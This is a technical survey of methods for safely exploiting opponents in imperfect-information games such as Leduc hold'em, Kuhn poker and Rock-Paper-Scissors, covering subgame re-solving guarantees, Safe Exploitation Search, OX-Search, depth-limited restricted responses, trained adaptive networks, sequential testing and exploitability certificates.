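*Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition* (Burch, Johanson and Bowling, 2013) introduced the first re-solving method with a guarantee for the whole game. At the start of the subgame, the method lets the simulated opponent choose, for each possible hand, whether to play on or to stop and receive what it would have won with that hand against the blueprint. If a new strategy is weaker than the blueprint against some hand, the simulated opponent plays on with that hand, and the solver has to fix the weakness. In the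 example above, stopping is worth zero, so unless the solver plays uniformly, the opponent does better by continuing with at least one of the three actions.

Working backwards from the subgame proves the guarantee. Suppose the opponent's best possible payoff is no higher than before for every hand they could hold at the start of the subgame. At each of the opponent's earlier decisions, the best payoff is the highest of several options, none of which has improved. At each earlier chance event or decision by the player, the payoff is an average with the same weights as before. So neither the opponent's best payoff for the whole game nor the player's exploitability can have risen.

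This kind of re-solving needs only two things from the earlier solution, which are the probability that the player holds each hand and the value of each of the opponent's hands. *Student of Games* (2021) describes continual re-solving, which repeats re-solving at every decision. The argument above is for two-player zero-sum games, and *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games* (2026) considers games with more players.

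Several strategies may satisfy the guarantee, and some win more than others. *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) uses stricter versions of equilibrium to choose among them. In its experiments, the resulting strategies improved on the blueprint by about as much as unsafe re-solving did, without the risk of doing worse than the blueprint. But this method still doesn't model a particular opponent.

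### Safe Exploitation Search

Liu and colleagues add an opponent model in a method called Safe Exploitation Search (SES). For each hand i that the opponent might hold at the start of the subgame, let mᵢ(σ) be the margin of a new strategy σ. This is the hand's value to the opponent under the blueprint minus the most the opponent can earn with it against σ. A positive margin is an improvement for the player. If the model gives hand i the probability p̂ᵢ, SES chooses the strategy that solves

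$$\max_{\sigma}\;\alpha\sum_i\hat p_i\,m_i(\sigma)+(1-\alpha)\min_i m_i(\sigma).$$

At α = 0, SES ignores the model and maximizes the smallest margin, a safe method known as max-margin re-solving. At α = 1, it relies entirely on the model's probabilities, as in unsafe re-solving.

To solve this problem with ordinary equilibrium software, Liu and colleagues make two copies of the subgame. With probability α, play goes to a copy that draws the opponent's hand from the model. Otherwise, it goes to a copy where the opponent chooses which hand to hold. The player can't tell the copies apart, much as in a restricted Nash response, but here the opponent plays freely in both copies once it has a hand, so the model affects only the probabilities of the hands.

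In the Rock-Paper-Scissors example, the opponent has no decisions left after the hidden choice, so the objective is α times the gain minus (1 − α) times the exploitability, and SES gives the restricted Nash response with p = α. In poker, the opponent usually has more decisions to make, and SES ignores any mistakes the model predicts in those later decisions.

SES has a bound on exploitability, but it depends on the model. Let Δ measure the error in the blueprint's hand values, and let τ be the largest relative difference between the model's probability for a hand and its probability in equilibrium. If (2τ + 1)α is below 1, then

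$$\mathrm{ex}(\sigma')\le \mathrm{ex}(\sigma^*)+\frac{2\Delta}{1-(2\tau+1)\alpha},$$

where σ′ is the player's complete strategy after re-solving, and σ\* is the least exploitable strategy that matches the blueprint outside the re-solved subgames. At α = 0, the last term is 2Δ. At α = 0.3, it is 5Δ if τ is 0.5 and 20Δ if τ is 1, and there is no bound once τ reaches about 1.17.

Rare hands make this condition hard to meet. If an equilibrium opponent would hold a certain hand 1 per cent of the time and the model predicts 10 per cent, τ is at least 9, and the theorem gives no bound when α is 1/19 or more. Milec and colleagues similarly object that the bound is weakest against opponents who play very differently from equilibrium, who are the ones most worth exploiting.

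Liu and colleagues tested SES in Leduc hold'em and Flop Hold'em against an approximate equilibrium strategy and against blueprints with randomly altered action probabilities, with a 30 or 70 per cent chance of a change at each information set. Even the altered blueprints were fairly strong players. In Flop Hold'em, winnings rose with α as long as the error in the hand probabilities was at most 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 2. The improvement in Leduc was small because the blueprint was already close to equilibrium.

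Liu and colleagues also compared SES with a version that made the opponent follow the model throughout one copy of the subgame, as in a restricted Nash response. The table shows the results with a small modelling error of 0.1. They give no units. They caution that the same weight does not mean the same thing in both methods, so it is fairer to compare how exploitable the methods are at the same level of winnings, and SES is less exploitable on that comparison.

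| Weight on the model | SES, exploitability | SES, winnings | Full model, exploitability | Full model, winnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.43 | 5.15 | 29.43 | 5.15 |
| 0.3 | 28.06 | 6.21 | 34.75 | 1.63 |
| 0.7 | 41.95 | 6.00 | 134.37 | −27.22 |
| 1 | 55.10 | 3.30 | 981.47 | −88.94 |

With a weight of 0.3, SES won slightly more than with no model and was slightly less exploitable, but with full weight it won less than with no model. The other version did much worse because it also relied on the model's predictions of later actions. In Flop Hold'em, SES with a limit of 10 seconds won about as much as the restricted Nash response that took 190 seconds per hand, and was much less exploitable.

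Using so little of the model also limits how much SES can win. When Milec and colleagues tested it in Leduc against weaker opponents, it was almost unexploitable but gained only slightly more than the most profitable equilibrium strategy. It gained nothing in a two-round version of Rock-Paper-Scissors that revealed both choices after each round, because the opponent has no hidden information for the model to predict at the start of a round.

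### OX-Search

Ge and colleagues argue that an agent should not have to choose a weight such as α, because the wrong choice can make it more exploitable than the blueprint. They propose a standard called adaptation safety, which requires that adapting to an opponent never raises the agent's exploitability above the blueprint's. Their method, Opponent-eXploitation Search (OX-Search), uses the same margins as SES but treats safety as a constraint:

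$$\max_{\sigma}\;\sum_i\hat p_i\,m_i(\sigma)\quad\text{subject to}\quad m_i(\sigma)\ge 0\ \text{ for every } i.$$

The search must not make any hand more valuable to the opponent than it was under the blueprint. Exploitability therefore cannot rise, by the backward argument above, however wrong the model is. The agent can repeat the search at later decisions without losing this protection.

The constraints are stricter than adaptation safety requires. In Ge and colleagues' earlier Rock-Paper-Scissors example, switching from a blueprint with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 to a strategy with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 leaves exploitability unchanged, so the switch is adaptation-safe.

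However, OX-Search would not make this switch if it started after the opponent's hidden choice. The blueprint wins 0.25 against rock, breaks even against paper and loses 0.25 to scissors. A new strategy must do at least as well against all three. Since any strategy's three payoffs sum to zero, doing better against one means doing worse against another, so OX-Search has to keep the blueprint.

OX-Search can choose from more strategies when the blueprint makes mistakes that can be corrected without doing worse against any opponent. Suppose the player has a fourth action, forfeiting, which always loses 1 point, and the blueprint chooses all four actions equally often, so it loses 0.25 on average against every opponent action. OX-Search can use any strategy whose expected loss never exceeds 0.25, so with the usual model (rock 1/2, paper 1/4, scissors 1/4) it finds the ε-safe best response for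 ε = 0.25. This raises the expected payoff against the model from −0.25 to 0.125 and leaves exploitability unchanged.

Ge and colleagues also prove a minimum improvement against an opponent who plays perfectly for the rest of the hand. Let d be the largest margin the player could secure against every hand at once. If the model never overstates a hand's probability by more than a fraction e of its estimate, the player's payoff improves by at least (1 − e)d. But if the blueprint is an exact equilibrium strategy, d is zero in any subgame that an equilibrium opponent would enter.

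To solve large games quickly, Ge and colleagues replace the constraints with penalties for negative margins and cap each penalty at β. If β is too low, the solution can break the constraints. This may have happened if the simulated opponent always plays on with some hand, and the program can then raise β and solve again. If β stays fixed, exploitability can rise by at most the difference between the game's highest and lowest payoffs, divided by β.

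The Flop Hold'em experiment used 400 groups of hands and settings that imply β = 1/8. The bound is then eight times the entire range of payoffs, so it imposes no real limit. The evidence for safety in that experiment therefore comes from the measured exploitability. In the main tests, it stayed below the blueprint's at every level of modelling error in both Leduc and Flop Hold'em. SES, with α set to 0.3, lowered exploitability in Flop Hold'em but was less successful in Leduc. In additional tests on Liar's Dice, some of OX-Search's strategies broke the constraints.

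OX-Search won about as much as SES in Leduc and more in Flop Hold'em. It also did best in both games when the real opponent played closer to equilibrium than the model predicted. Against weaker opponents in Leduc, it won more than the blueprint but less than SES and the full-model version. Both of those became more exploitable than the blueprint even with small modelling errors.

### Which baseline should define safety

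Safe exploitation methods usually measure possible losses relative to the game value. Ge and colleagues consider this too strict for large games, because no one can compute an exact equilibrium strategy and the agent is already exploitable before it adapts. They see no reason to forbid an adaptation that has the same worst case as the blueprint the agent would otherwise play. Jeary and Turrini's prime-safety applies the same reasoning to repeated games.

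This baseline lets a program compare two strategies hand by hand without knowing the game value. It also separates the risk of adapting from the risk the agent had already accepted, but it does not limit the total loss. In Jeary and Turrini's game with four bet sizes, one starting strategy guaranteed about −0.06 chips per hand and another about −0.30. An agent could be safe relative to either, despite the large difference in possible losses.

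The relative standard can also permit more risk when the blueprint is worse. In the example with forfeits, ordinary re-solving could replace the blueprint with uniform play and reduce exploitability to zero. OX-Search instead exploits the opponent and leaves exploitability at 0.25. That is no higher than the blueprint's exploitability, but it is 0.25 higher than ordinary re-solving could have achieved with the same amount of searching.

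Adaptation safety also depends only on the size of the worst loss, not on which opponents can inflict it. The switch from 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 to 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 removes a weakness against scissors and creates one against paper. This matters if the actual opponents are more likely to find the new weakness. OX-Search's separate constraint for each hand gives some protection against this, which is a good reason to prefer it to the definition alone. Anyone using the relative standard should still report the blueprint's exploitability, or at least an estimate.

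### Depth-limited restricted responses

Milec and colleagues measure safety from the game value and use more of the opponent model than SES or OX-Search. Their method is designed for games in which even a subgame is too large to solve to the end. The program looks a limited number of actions ahead and uses a value function, usually a neural network, to estimate the payoffs beyond that point. At each decision, it takes the following steps:

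1. Build the restricted Nash game for the chosen p as far as the depth limit.
2. Estimate the payoffs at the limit by assuming that both players follow an equilibrium from there on.
3. Solve this limited game and choose an action.
4. At the next decision, extend the search, keeping the player's earlier strategy fixed.

The usual added choices do not work well here because they are meant to prevent any increase in exploitability, while an exploiting player has to accept some increase and know how large it is. Milec and colleagues show the problem in a small game. Chance picks a red or green coin, the opponent places it heads or tails up, and the player, who sees nothing, decides whether to play or quit. In the worst case, playing loses 3 points on average.

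When the simulated opponent can choose between playing on and stopping, this loss is estimated at 3.5, because the opponent can play on with both placements of the same coin, while a real opponent has to pick one. The max-margin version gives 2, because it lets the opponent choose only one of the four situations and so counts the loss from only one coin. The overestimate makes the player too cautious, and the underestimate makes the player too exploitable.

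Their solution keeps all the previously searched parts of the game in the calculation, so that the free opponent can change earlier decisions too. The search then grows at every step, and the total work increases with the square of the game's length. This is practical for poker and Goofspiel but not for a long game such as Stratego.

If the value function and the solutions are exact, the method earns at least the game value against the modelled opponent, and its exploitability is at most p/(1 − p) times its gain, the same bound as for ordinary restricted responses. Errors in either weaken both guarantees. In Leduc, exploitability sometimes exceeded the gain when the opponent was close to equilibrium and the value function was imprecise. In most other cases, the method could achieve more than half of the largest possible gain with almost no exploitability.

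Milec and colleagues also tested the version with p = 1, which is a depth-limited best response with no protection against a wrong model. The next table shows its gain against opponents who chose actions uniformly at random, as a percentage of the full best response's gain.

| Game | One action ahead | Three actions ahead | Five actions ahead | Most profitable equilibrium strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
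| Leduc hold'em | 74.4 | 96 | 97.1 | 32.6 |
| Goofspiel with six cards | 90.7 | 100 | 100 | 45.9 |

The same unprotected version played full no-limit hold'em against SlumBot, a public poker program whose author had shared its strategy with the researchers. The unprotected version won 1,774 ± 137 thousandths of a big blind per hand, while an earlier method that looks one action ahead won 1,388 ± 150. A player who folds every hand loses 750, so SlumBot was highly exploitable. The match does not show how well the restricted version would balance gain and risk in a game of that size.

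### Mistakes beyond the depth limit

The value function assumes perfect play beyond the depth limit, so the search can miss an opponent's later mistakes. Milec and colleagues give the example of a modified game of matching pennies. The player wins 1 point for correctly guessing heads. If the player correctly guesses tails, the opponent chooses whether the player wins 1 point or 10. The modelled opponent chooses heads two thirds of the time, but always gives the player 10 points for correctly guessing tails.

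Guessing tails earns 10/3 on average against this opponent, and the equilibrium strategy, which guesses each side equally often, earns 2. If the search stops before the opponent decides how much to pay, it assumes a payment of 1. The player then always guesses heads and earns only 2/3. This is above the game value of 1/2, as the guarantee requires, but far below the equilibrium strategy's 2.

*Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* replaces the value function with a short list of complete strategies for each player. At the depth limit, both players choose from their lists, and a table gives the expected payoff for each pair of choices. When the opponent has to follow the model, its list contains only the modelled strategy, so the payoffs reflect the later mistakes the model predicts. The program can estimate these payoffs by simulating play.

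The paper tests this on a two-by-two version of Battleships with one single-square ship. The opponent always fires at the top-left square last, so a player who hides the ship there wins every game. The earlier method won only 25 per cent of games, which is the value of the game, when its search covered one or two of the opponent's future moves. It had to search three moves to find the right placement. The new method won every game with a search of one move.

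In Leduc, one test opponent only checked or folded in the first betting round and only bet or called in the second. The earlier method won 1 chip per hand, the amount the opponent gives up by folding at once. The new method won 2.3 by exploiting the reckless play in the second round. Against 1,000 randomly generated opponents, the difference was much smaller, 2.54 chips compared with 2.48. In a Battleships game with more than 10⁵⁰ possible histories, the new method again found the best place for a ship.

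The main limitation is the length of the lists. If they contain every pure strategy that could be worth playing, the method gives an exact restricted Nash response, but even on a five-by-five Battleships board with two small ships, that could mean about 10²⁵ strategies. In the Leduc tests, the player's list had only two strategies, one very passive and one very aggressive, and no value of p produced an unexploitable strategy. A short list for the free opponent also leaves the player unprotected against later play that the list does not represent.

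### Networks trained to adapt

Another approach is to train a neural network on matches against many opponents, so that it learns to adjust its play based on the actions it observes. *StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026) uses a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to play Leduc hold'em. The network receives information about the current hand and running counts of the opponent's folds, calls and raises in different situations. It has one output that predicts the opponent's next action and another that chooses the agent's own.

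The network first learns to imitate an equilibrium strategy. It then practises predicting opponents' actions while the agent continues to play that strategy. In the last phase, it learns to imitate a mixture of the equilibrium strategy and the best response to each training opponent. The weight on the equilibrium strategy depends on the opponent's exploitability x, in big blinds per hand:

$$\lambda(x)=0.35\cdot\max\!\left(0,\;1-\frac{x}{0.40}\right).$$

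The weight is 0.35 for an equilibrium opponent, 0.175 for one with an exploitability of 0.2, and zero for one with an exploitability of 0.4 or more. It guides training but does not limit the finished agent's exploitability.

Caen and colleagues trained the network against 50 altered versions of the equilibrium strategy and tested it against 12 new ones. The test opponents had six styles, such as calling or raising too often, each at two strengths. Over 9,000 hands against each opponent, the agent won an average of 0.106 big blinds per hand more than an equilibrium player did on the same deals, and it did better than that player against eight of the 12 opponents.

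Most of that average comes from one opponent, an extremely aggressive player from whom StratFormer won an extra 0.821. Without this opponent, the average improvement is 0.041. StratFormer did worst against the weaker version of the player who calls too often, scoring 0.171 below the equilibrium player. Caen and colleagues suggest that StratFormer bluffed too much against someone who rarely folds.

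*AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) trains a network through trial and error rather than by showing it the best responses. It extends an earlier poker agent, AlphaHoldem, with a transformer that summarises each completed hand and then combines the summaries. The agent trains against strong earlier versions of itself, a wider selection of past versions, and hand-designed weak players, such as one that always calls and one that nearly always folds.

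Murgoci and colleagues tested the agent in Kuhn and Leduc poker against the weak players from training and against new ones. They also tested it with the record of earlier hands hidden. The next table gives average winnings per hand, in units they call chips and big blinds interchangeably. The last column gives the average of the best-response payoffs they computed for each opponent.

| Game and opponents | AlphaExploitem | With earlier hands hidden | Equilibrium player | Best response |
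|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc, seen in training | 1.10 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 1.53 |
| Leduc, new | 1.16 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 1.92 |
| Kuhn, seen in training | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| Kuhn, new | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

The record of earlier hands accounted for about half the agent's winnings in Leduc and most of them in Kuhn. The raw winnings in Leduc support Murgoci and colleagues' conclusion that the agent exploits new opponents as well as familiar ones, but the new opponents there were also easier to exploit. As a share of the best-response payoff, the agent's winnings fell from 72 per cent against familiar opponents to 60 per cent against new ones in Leduc, and from about 94 to 49 per cent in Kuhn.

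### Average winnings and worst-case losses

Both papers test their trained agents against an equilibrium player, but neither measures the agents' exploitability. AlphaExploitem came close to breaking even in Leduc, and StratFormer did 0.050 big blinds per hand worse than an equilibrium player on the same deals. Caen and colleagues describe this as near-equilibrium safety.

A good result against an equilibrium player is weak evidence of safety, because equilibrium strategies aren't designed to exploit opponents. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, a player who always chooses paper still breaks even against uniform play. The same problem appears in Murgoci and colleagues' poker results. Two of their weak Kuhn players, one overly aggressive and one overly cautious, tie with the equilibrium player on average but lose 0.25 chips per hand to a best response.

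A loss to any opponent, by contrast, sets a minimum for exploitability. StratFormer lost 0.165 big blinds per hand to the player who calls too often, so its worst-case loss is probably at least about that large, which is more than three times the 0.050 figure. This opponent was not designed to beat StratFormer, and one that was could win more.

Adding more test opponents makes an average more informative, but it cannot rule out a more harmful opponent that was not tested. The networks also adapt their play to what they have seen, so an opponent could fake a weakness for many hands and then exploit the response. One of the new Kuhn players switched between aggressive play and constant folding every 50 hands, regardless of what the agent did. To measure the worst case, researchers would have to search for the most harmful opponent over a whole match, including all the ways of misleading the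 network. Li and Huang's agent instead computes an upper bound on a strategy's exploitability, called a certificate, before playing it.

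## Evidence and safety checks before a strategy is played

Before exploiting an opponent, an agent has to find out whether the opponent's weakness is real and how much the planned response could lose. More data can settle only the first question, because even a response to a perfectly accurate model can lose heavily if the opponent changes strategy. Li and Huang's agent therefore uses a statistical test to confirm a weakness and a separate, full worst-case calculation to decide whether to play the response.

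### Testing for a weakness after every hand

A player who repeats an ordinary 5 per cent significance test after every hand will almost certainly get a false alarm in a long enough match.

*Test-then-Punish* (2026) describes a test for repeated games that allows constant checking. It uses an e-process, which works like a gambler's bankroll. The gambler starts with 1 unit and bets against the hypothesis that the opponent follows a certain strategy. If the hypothesis is true, the bankroll Mₜ doesn't grow on average, and Ville's inequality limits the chance that it ever becomes large:

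$$P\big(M_t\ge 1/\gamma\ \text{ for some } t\big)\le\gamma.$$

Suppose a player in Rock-Paper-Scissors tests whether the opponent plays uniformly, and suspects that the opponent instead follows the usual model (rock 1/2, paper 1/4, scissors 1/4). The player starts with a bankroll of 1 and multiplies it by 1.5 after each rock, the ratio of 1/2 to 1/3, and by 0.75 after any other move. Against uniform play, the average multiplier is exactly 1. Against the model, the bankroll typically reaches 20 after about 51 rounds. The player can then reject uniform play with at most a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, however often they checked. A one-off chi-squared test needs about 48 rounds, so constant checking adds about three rounds here, but the difference is this small only because the player guessed the right alternative. *Test-then-Punish* uses the frequencies observed so far to choose the bets,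 so the player doesn't have to guess.

*Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead uses bets on payoffs. The bankroll grows when an observed action earns less than some alternative would have. A test of this kind can miss weaknesses that don't lower the opponent's payoff against the current strategy, such as always bluffing with a jack against an equilibrium player in Kuhn poker. Li and Huang compare action frequencies, which can reveal these weaknesses too.

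### A cautious model from confirmed deviations

In Leduc hold'em, Li and Huang group the opponent's information sets into 12 pools by betting round, hand strength and whether the opponent faces a raise. The agent tracks 30 action frequencies across these pools. If the opponent's card stays hidden, the agent divides the observation among the cards the opponent could have held. It applies the same procedure to 20,000 simulated hands between equilibrium players to calculate the equilibrium frequencies, so the guesswork about hidden cards affects both the observed and the equilibrium frequencies.

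Each frequency has a confidence interval that the agent can check at any time. Against a fixed opponent, all 30 intervals contain the true frequencies throughout the match with at least 95 per cent probability, under some simplifying assumptions about hidden cards. The agent treats a deviation as confirmed only if the whole interval is more than 0.10 away from the equilibrium frequency.

For example, suppose an equilibrium player folds 30 per cent of the time in one pool, and the opponent has folded 75 times out of 100. Li and Huang's formula gives an interval of about 0.75 ± 0.23, or 0.52 to 0.98. The agent then assumes the smallest deviation the interval allows, 0.52 − 0.30 = 0.22, rather than the observed 0.45.

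The model adds 0.22 to the equilibrium folding probability at every information set in the pool and reduces the other actions in proportion. If an equilibrium player would fold a certain hand 10 per cent of the time, the model predicts 32 per cent. Setting every folding probability to 0.52 instead would make the model predict less folding for a hand that an equilibrium player folds 80 per cent of the time, which is the opposite of what the evidence suggests. In pools without a confirmed deviation, the model uses the equilibrium strategy.

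### The certificate and the loss bound

The agent reconsiders its strategy at set points, which in an 800-hand match come after 40, 80, 160, 320, 480 and 640 hands. If it has confirmed no deviations, it plays the equilibrium strategy. Otherwise, it takes these steps:

1. Compute a restricted response to the cautious model, applying the current probability p at each information set.
2. Find the opponent's best response to this complete strategy in the original game, and use it to calculate the certificate.
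3. If the certificate is over budget, reduce p and repeat the first two steps.
4. If it is within budget, try up to two higher values of p, stopping if one fails the check.
5. Play the last strategy that passed, without any changes, until the next checkpoint.

The permitted values of p are 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. At p = 0, the agent returns to the equilibrium strategy.

The certificate B(σ₁) is the exploitability of σ₁, the strategy the agent is about to play.

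Let σ₁ᵗ be the strategy for hand t, and ε the budget. Exploitability covers every strategy the opponent could use, so whichever strategy σ₂ᵗ they choose,

$$u_1(\sigma_1^t,\sigma_2^t)\ \ge\ \min_{\sigma_2}u_1(\sigma_1^t,\sigma_2)\ =\ v_1-B(\sigma_1^t)\ \ge\ v_1-\varepsilon.$$

This holds even if the opponent knows σ₁ᵗ and everything that has happened in the match. Over T hands, the expected total loss relative to the game value is therefore at most Tε. In practice, the computer only approximates v₁. If the approximation is off by at most η, the true limit is ε + η per hand.

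As with an ε-safe best response, the opponent model affects only which strategy the agent chooses. An error in the model can therefore reduce the agent's profit but cannot raise the expected loss above the budget.

The search can miss profitable strategies within the budget, because p picks out only the corners of the trade-off curve. In the Rock-Paper-Scissors example with a budget of 0.15, the agent would keep playing uniformly, even though an ε-safe best response would gain 0.075 per round.

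### Results in Leduc hold'em

Li and Huang tested the method against two groups of 12 opponents. The first group played an equilibrium strategy except for one or two glaring mistakes, such as folding the best possible hand. The second deviated slightly from equilibrium at every decision. The researchers ran ten 800-hand matches against each opponent, with a budget of 0.15 chips per hand. The table shows the average gain in chips per hand over the last fifth of each match.

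| Method | Gain | Opponents exploited | Highest exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to the true strategy | 1.169 | 24 of 24 | 6.11 |
| Best response to the model in half the hands | 0.227 | 13 of 24 | 2.04 |
| Certified response | 0.209 | 13 of 24 | 0.150 |
| Restricted response, p = 0.5 throughout | 0.193 | 13 of 24 | 0.143 |
| All-or-nothing test | 0.034 | 11 of 24 | Not measured |

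The certified agent won almost as much as the mixture that used a full best response, with less than a tenth of the exploitability. The all-or-nothing method played the equilibrium strategy and occasionally tried a counter-strategy, switching to a full best response only after its actual winnings confirmed a profit. It lost to three opponents because it kept losing in trials that never reached a conclusion.

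In a separate test on six of the opponents, a budget of 0.30 gave a gain of 0.234 with a highest exploitability of 0.254, almost the same as with a fixed p of 0.7. The certificate therefore did not improve the trade-off between risk and gain, but it let the designer set the limit on exploitability directly.

Most of the gain came from the opponents with glaring mistakes. With p fixed at 0.5, the agent gained 0.370 chips per hand against that group and 0.017 against the group with diffuse errors.

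### An opponent who fakes a weakness

In the bait-then-punish test, the opponent first showed a strong diffuse weakness. Once the agent began to exploit it, the opponent switched to a best response against the agent's current strategy. Over the match, the agent lost an average of 0.009 chips per hand with the budget and 1.25 without it, which is worse than folding every hand.

A second opponent played a best response from the start and recalculated it whenever the agent changed strategy. The agent's worst expected loss in any hand was 0.0633, which equalled the certificate at that point, so the bound is tight. Without a budget, the agent lost 1.79 per hand. A third opponent played an equilibrium strategy for 400 hands before deviating, and the agent kept to its equilibrium strategy.

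The highest certificate in these three tests was 0.069, less than half the budget. The agent had confirmed too little to take more risk, so the small loss of 0.009 is partly due to its caution. A more convincing bait could cause a larger loss. Li and Huang checked 36,000 hands in Leduc and two other games and found no loss that exceeded the certificate by more than a small numerical tolerance. Since the bound follows from the definition of the certificate, these checks mainly show that the program works correctly.

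### The shortage of evidence

An 800-hand match gives only 40 to 155 observations per pool. Even with 155 observations, Li and Huang's interval extends about 0.18 on either side of the observed frequency. The agent also requires a margin of 0.10, so it reacts only when the opponent's observed frequency differs from equilibrium by at least about 0.28. Confirming that a frequency has changed from 0.10 to 0.28 takes roughly 1,000 observations.

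Longer matches let the agent try to exploit more opponents. Using a different interval formula and a margin of 0.05, it began to exploit 1 of the 12 diffuse opponents within 800 hands, 5 within 2,400 and 7 within 5,000. Two of those seven attempts lost about 0.002 chips per hand on average, so confirming that an opponent deviates from equilibrium does not guarantee that the chosen response will profit from it.

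A larger version of Leduc with five ranks showed the same pattern: the agent exploited 0, 1 and 4 of 12 diffuse opponents over the same three match lengths. The agent can also miss large mistakes if they are rare. Li and Huang designed three opponents for this game who made serious mistakes in a situation involving a pair. A best response could win 1.30 to 1.39 chips per hand from them, but the agent won nothing because the situation came up too rarely to confirm the mistakes within 800 hands.

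In a small version of Liar's Dice, the agent gained 0.181 per hand, compared with 0.031 for the all-or-nothing test. Both players reveal their dice at the end of every hand, so the agent never has to guess what the opponent held.

### Limits on game size and total loss

In Leduc, calculating the certificate took about 3 milliseconds and each restricted response took 6.6 seconds, but standard Leduc has only 288 information sets. Computing an exact best response between hands is not practical in a game as large as hold'em, and one computed in a smaller abstract game could miss weaknesses in the strategy. A search that fails to find the opponent's best reply understates the loss, so an approximate method would have to give a reliable upper bound. Li and Huang leave this for future work.

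The budget also applies to each hand separately. At 0.15 chips per hand, it allows an expected loss of 120 chips over 800 hands and 750 over 5,000. A player who folds every hand of Leduc loses 1 chip per hand, so the agent may lose 15 per cent as fast as that player for the whole match. To limit the total loss, a designer could set each hand's budget from a running allowance, such as the gifts the agent has received.

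### What an agent can safely learn about hidden cards

In poker, an agent may see only the hands that reach a showdown. Suppose an opponent facing a bet is equally likely to hold a strong or a weak hand, and a call leads straight to a showdown. In 1,000 such hands, the agent sees 400 calls with strong hands and 100 with weak ones. If the agent counts only these 500 hands, the opponent appears to call every time with both kinds. But the opponent should have held about 500 hands of each kind and folded the ones the agent didn't see, so the true calling rates are about 80 per cent with strong hands and 20 per cent with weak ones.

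Guo proves that collecting more showdowns does not correct the first method, because its estimates converge to the wrong values. In simulations, 100 per cent of its confidence intervals contained the true value with 10,000 hands or fewer, but about 70 per cent did with a million hands.

The corrected count works only if the agent reaches the situation often enough and the hand then continues to a showdown. An agent that rarely makes the bet will learn little about how the opponent responds. It could bet more often to find out, but this might lose chips.

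Guo limits the cost by allowing only strategies whose worst-case payoff is at most ρ below that of the agent's starting strategy. Call this set S(ρ). The safe observation capacity of an information set I is the highest probability of reaching it that the agent can arrange within the limit:

$$\kappa_\rho(I)=\max_{\sigma_1\in S(\rho)}\omega_{\sigma_1}(I).$$

Here ω includes the probabilities of the deal and the agent's own actions but leaves out the opponent's. Let π(I) be the probability that the opponent's choices lead to I and that the opponent then continues instead of folding. If the agent can take every such hand to a showdown, it gets a useful observation in a fraction κ_ρ(I)π(I) of all hands. To estimate the opponent's action probabilities to within ±w, it needs roughly

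$$N\approx\frac{1}{\kappa_\rho(I)\,\pi(I)\,w^2}$$

hands, ignoring constants and logarithms. Guo also proves that, under certain conditions, no method with the same loss limit can do substantially better.

The number of hands needed can be large even for a simplified game. Guo calculated it for 12 situations in a version of hold'em that covers only the last two betting rounds. With a permitted loss of ρ = 0.1 antes per hand, estimating a probability to within ±0.05 took a median of about 550,000 hands. Raising ρ to 0.5 reduced this to 260,000. In simulations, the observed rates of useful showdowns differed from the predictions by a median of 1.1 per cent.

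### Testing targeted observation

Guo's method, Safe Active De-censoring, first plays the starting strategy and looks for situations where the opponent's public actions differ from equilibrium. It then plays a safe strategy that reaches a showdown more often in those situations. From the results, it builds a set of strategies the opponent might be using and chooses the response with the best worst-case result against that set. Every strategy it plays must belong to S(ρ), including those it uses only to collect information.

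Guo compared this with using public actions alone and with investigating random situations. Each method had a million hands and ρ = 0.5. Each table entry gives the gain the method could guarantee against the strategies in its set, followed by the actual gain, both in antes per hand above the starting strategy's guarantee.

| Opponent's mistake | Public actions only | Random situations | Targeted situations | Best safe response |
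|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folds too often in the last round | 0.485 / 0.688 | 0.588 / 0.765 | 0.692 / 0.810 | 0.828 |
| Folds too often in the round before | 0.045 / 0.080 | 0.071 / 0.138 | 0.093 / 0.126 | 0.735 |
| Calls too often with strong hands | 0.232 / 0.310 | 0.294 / 0.397 | 0.297 / 0.377 | 1.434 |

Targeted observation gave the highest guarantees, although random observation had slightly higher actual gains against the second and third opponents. Against those two opponents, the targeted method achieved only 17 and 26 per cent of the best safe response's gain, even after a million hands (see the last column). With 100,000 hands, public actions alone gave higher guarantees than either targeted or random observation.

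The loss limit restricts learning. Guo also tried collecting data by choosing at random among all actions except folding, as an earlier method does. This raised the guarantees against the second and third opponents to 0.372 and 0.864. But the data-collecting strategy could lose up to 2.313 antes per hand, while the safe limit in this game was 0.543.

Public actions can also reveal nothing about a weakness, however many hands the agent plays. Guo designed an opponent who called more often with weak hands and folded more often with strong ones, but kept the overall frequencies at their equilibrium values. Three prearranged ways of forcing a showdown detected this opponent in all 100 simulations with 3,000 hands and caused no false alarms against an equilibrium player. This opponent is an extreme case. Against 54 more ordinary opponents, an agent with unlimited data could guarantee a median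 of 73 per cent of the safe gain from public actions alone.

These estimates assume that the opponent does not change strategy. In another test, the specially designed opponent dropped its weakness halfway through a million hands. An agent that used all the data calculated a guaranteed payoff of 0.134 antes per hand, but its actual payoff against the new strategy was −0.328. The gap grew as Guo added more hands. The worst-case limit covers any opponent, so it still held, but it allowed a large loss. An agent that used only recent hands returned to its starting strategy and avoided the loss.

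### Budgeting adaptation when the opponent changes

*SafeAdapt-Poker* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) limits how far an agent may deviate over a whole session from a fixed near-equilibrium strategy, called the anchor. The agent starts with a budget B, which it never refills. At every decision, it subtracts the Kullback-Leibler divergence between its new action probabilities and the anchor's. Once it has used up the budget, it plays the anchor for the rest of the session.

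At each decision, the agent considers several mixtures of the anchor and a learned exploitive strategy. One trained model estimates the risk that a mixture will lose more than a set amount if the agent returns to the anchor afterwards. Another estimates V(b), the value of having budget b left for later decisions. Among the mixtures that pass the risk check, the agent chooses the one that maximises

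$$\text{immediate gain}-\big[V(B_t)-V(B_t-k)\big],$$

where Bₜ is the remaining budget and k is the mixture's cost. Suppose a mixture would gain 0.03 chips now, but spending the budget on it would reduce expected later gains from 0.10 to 0.05. The agent plays the anchor, because the future cost of 0.05 is greater than the immediate gain.

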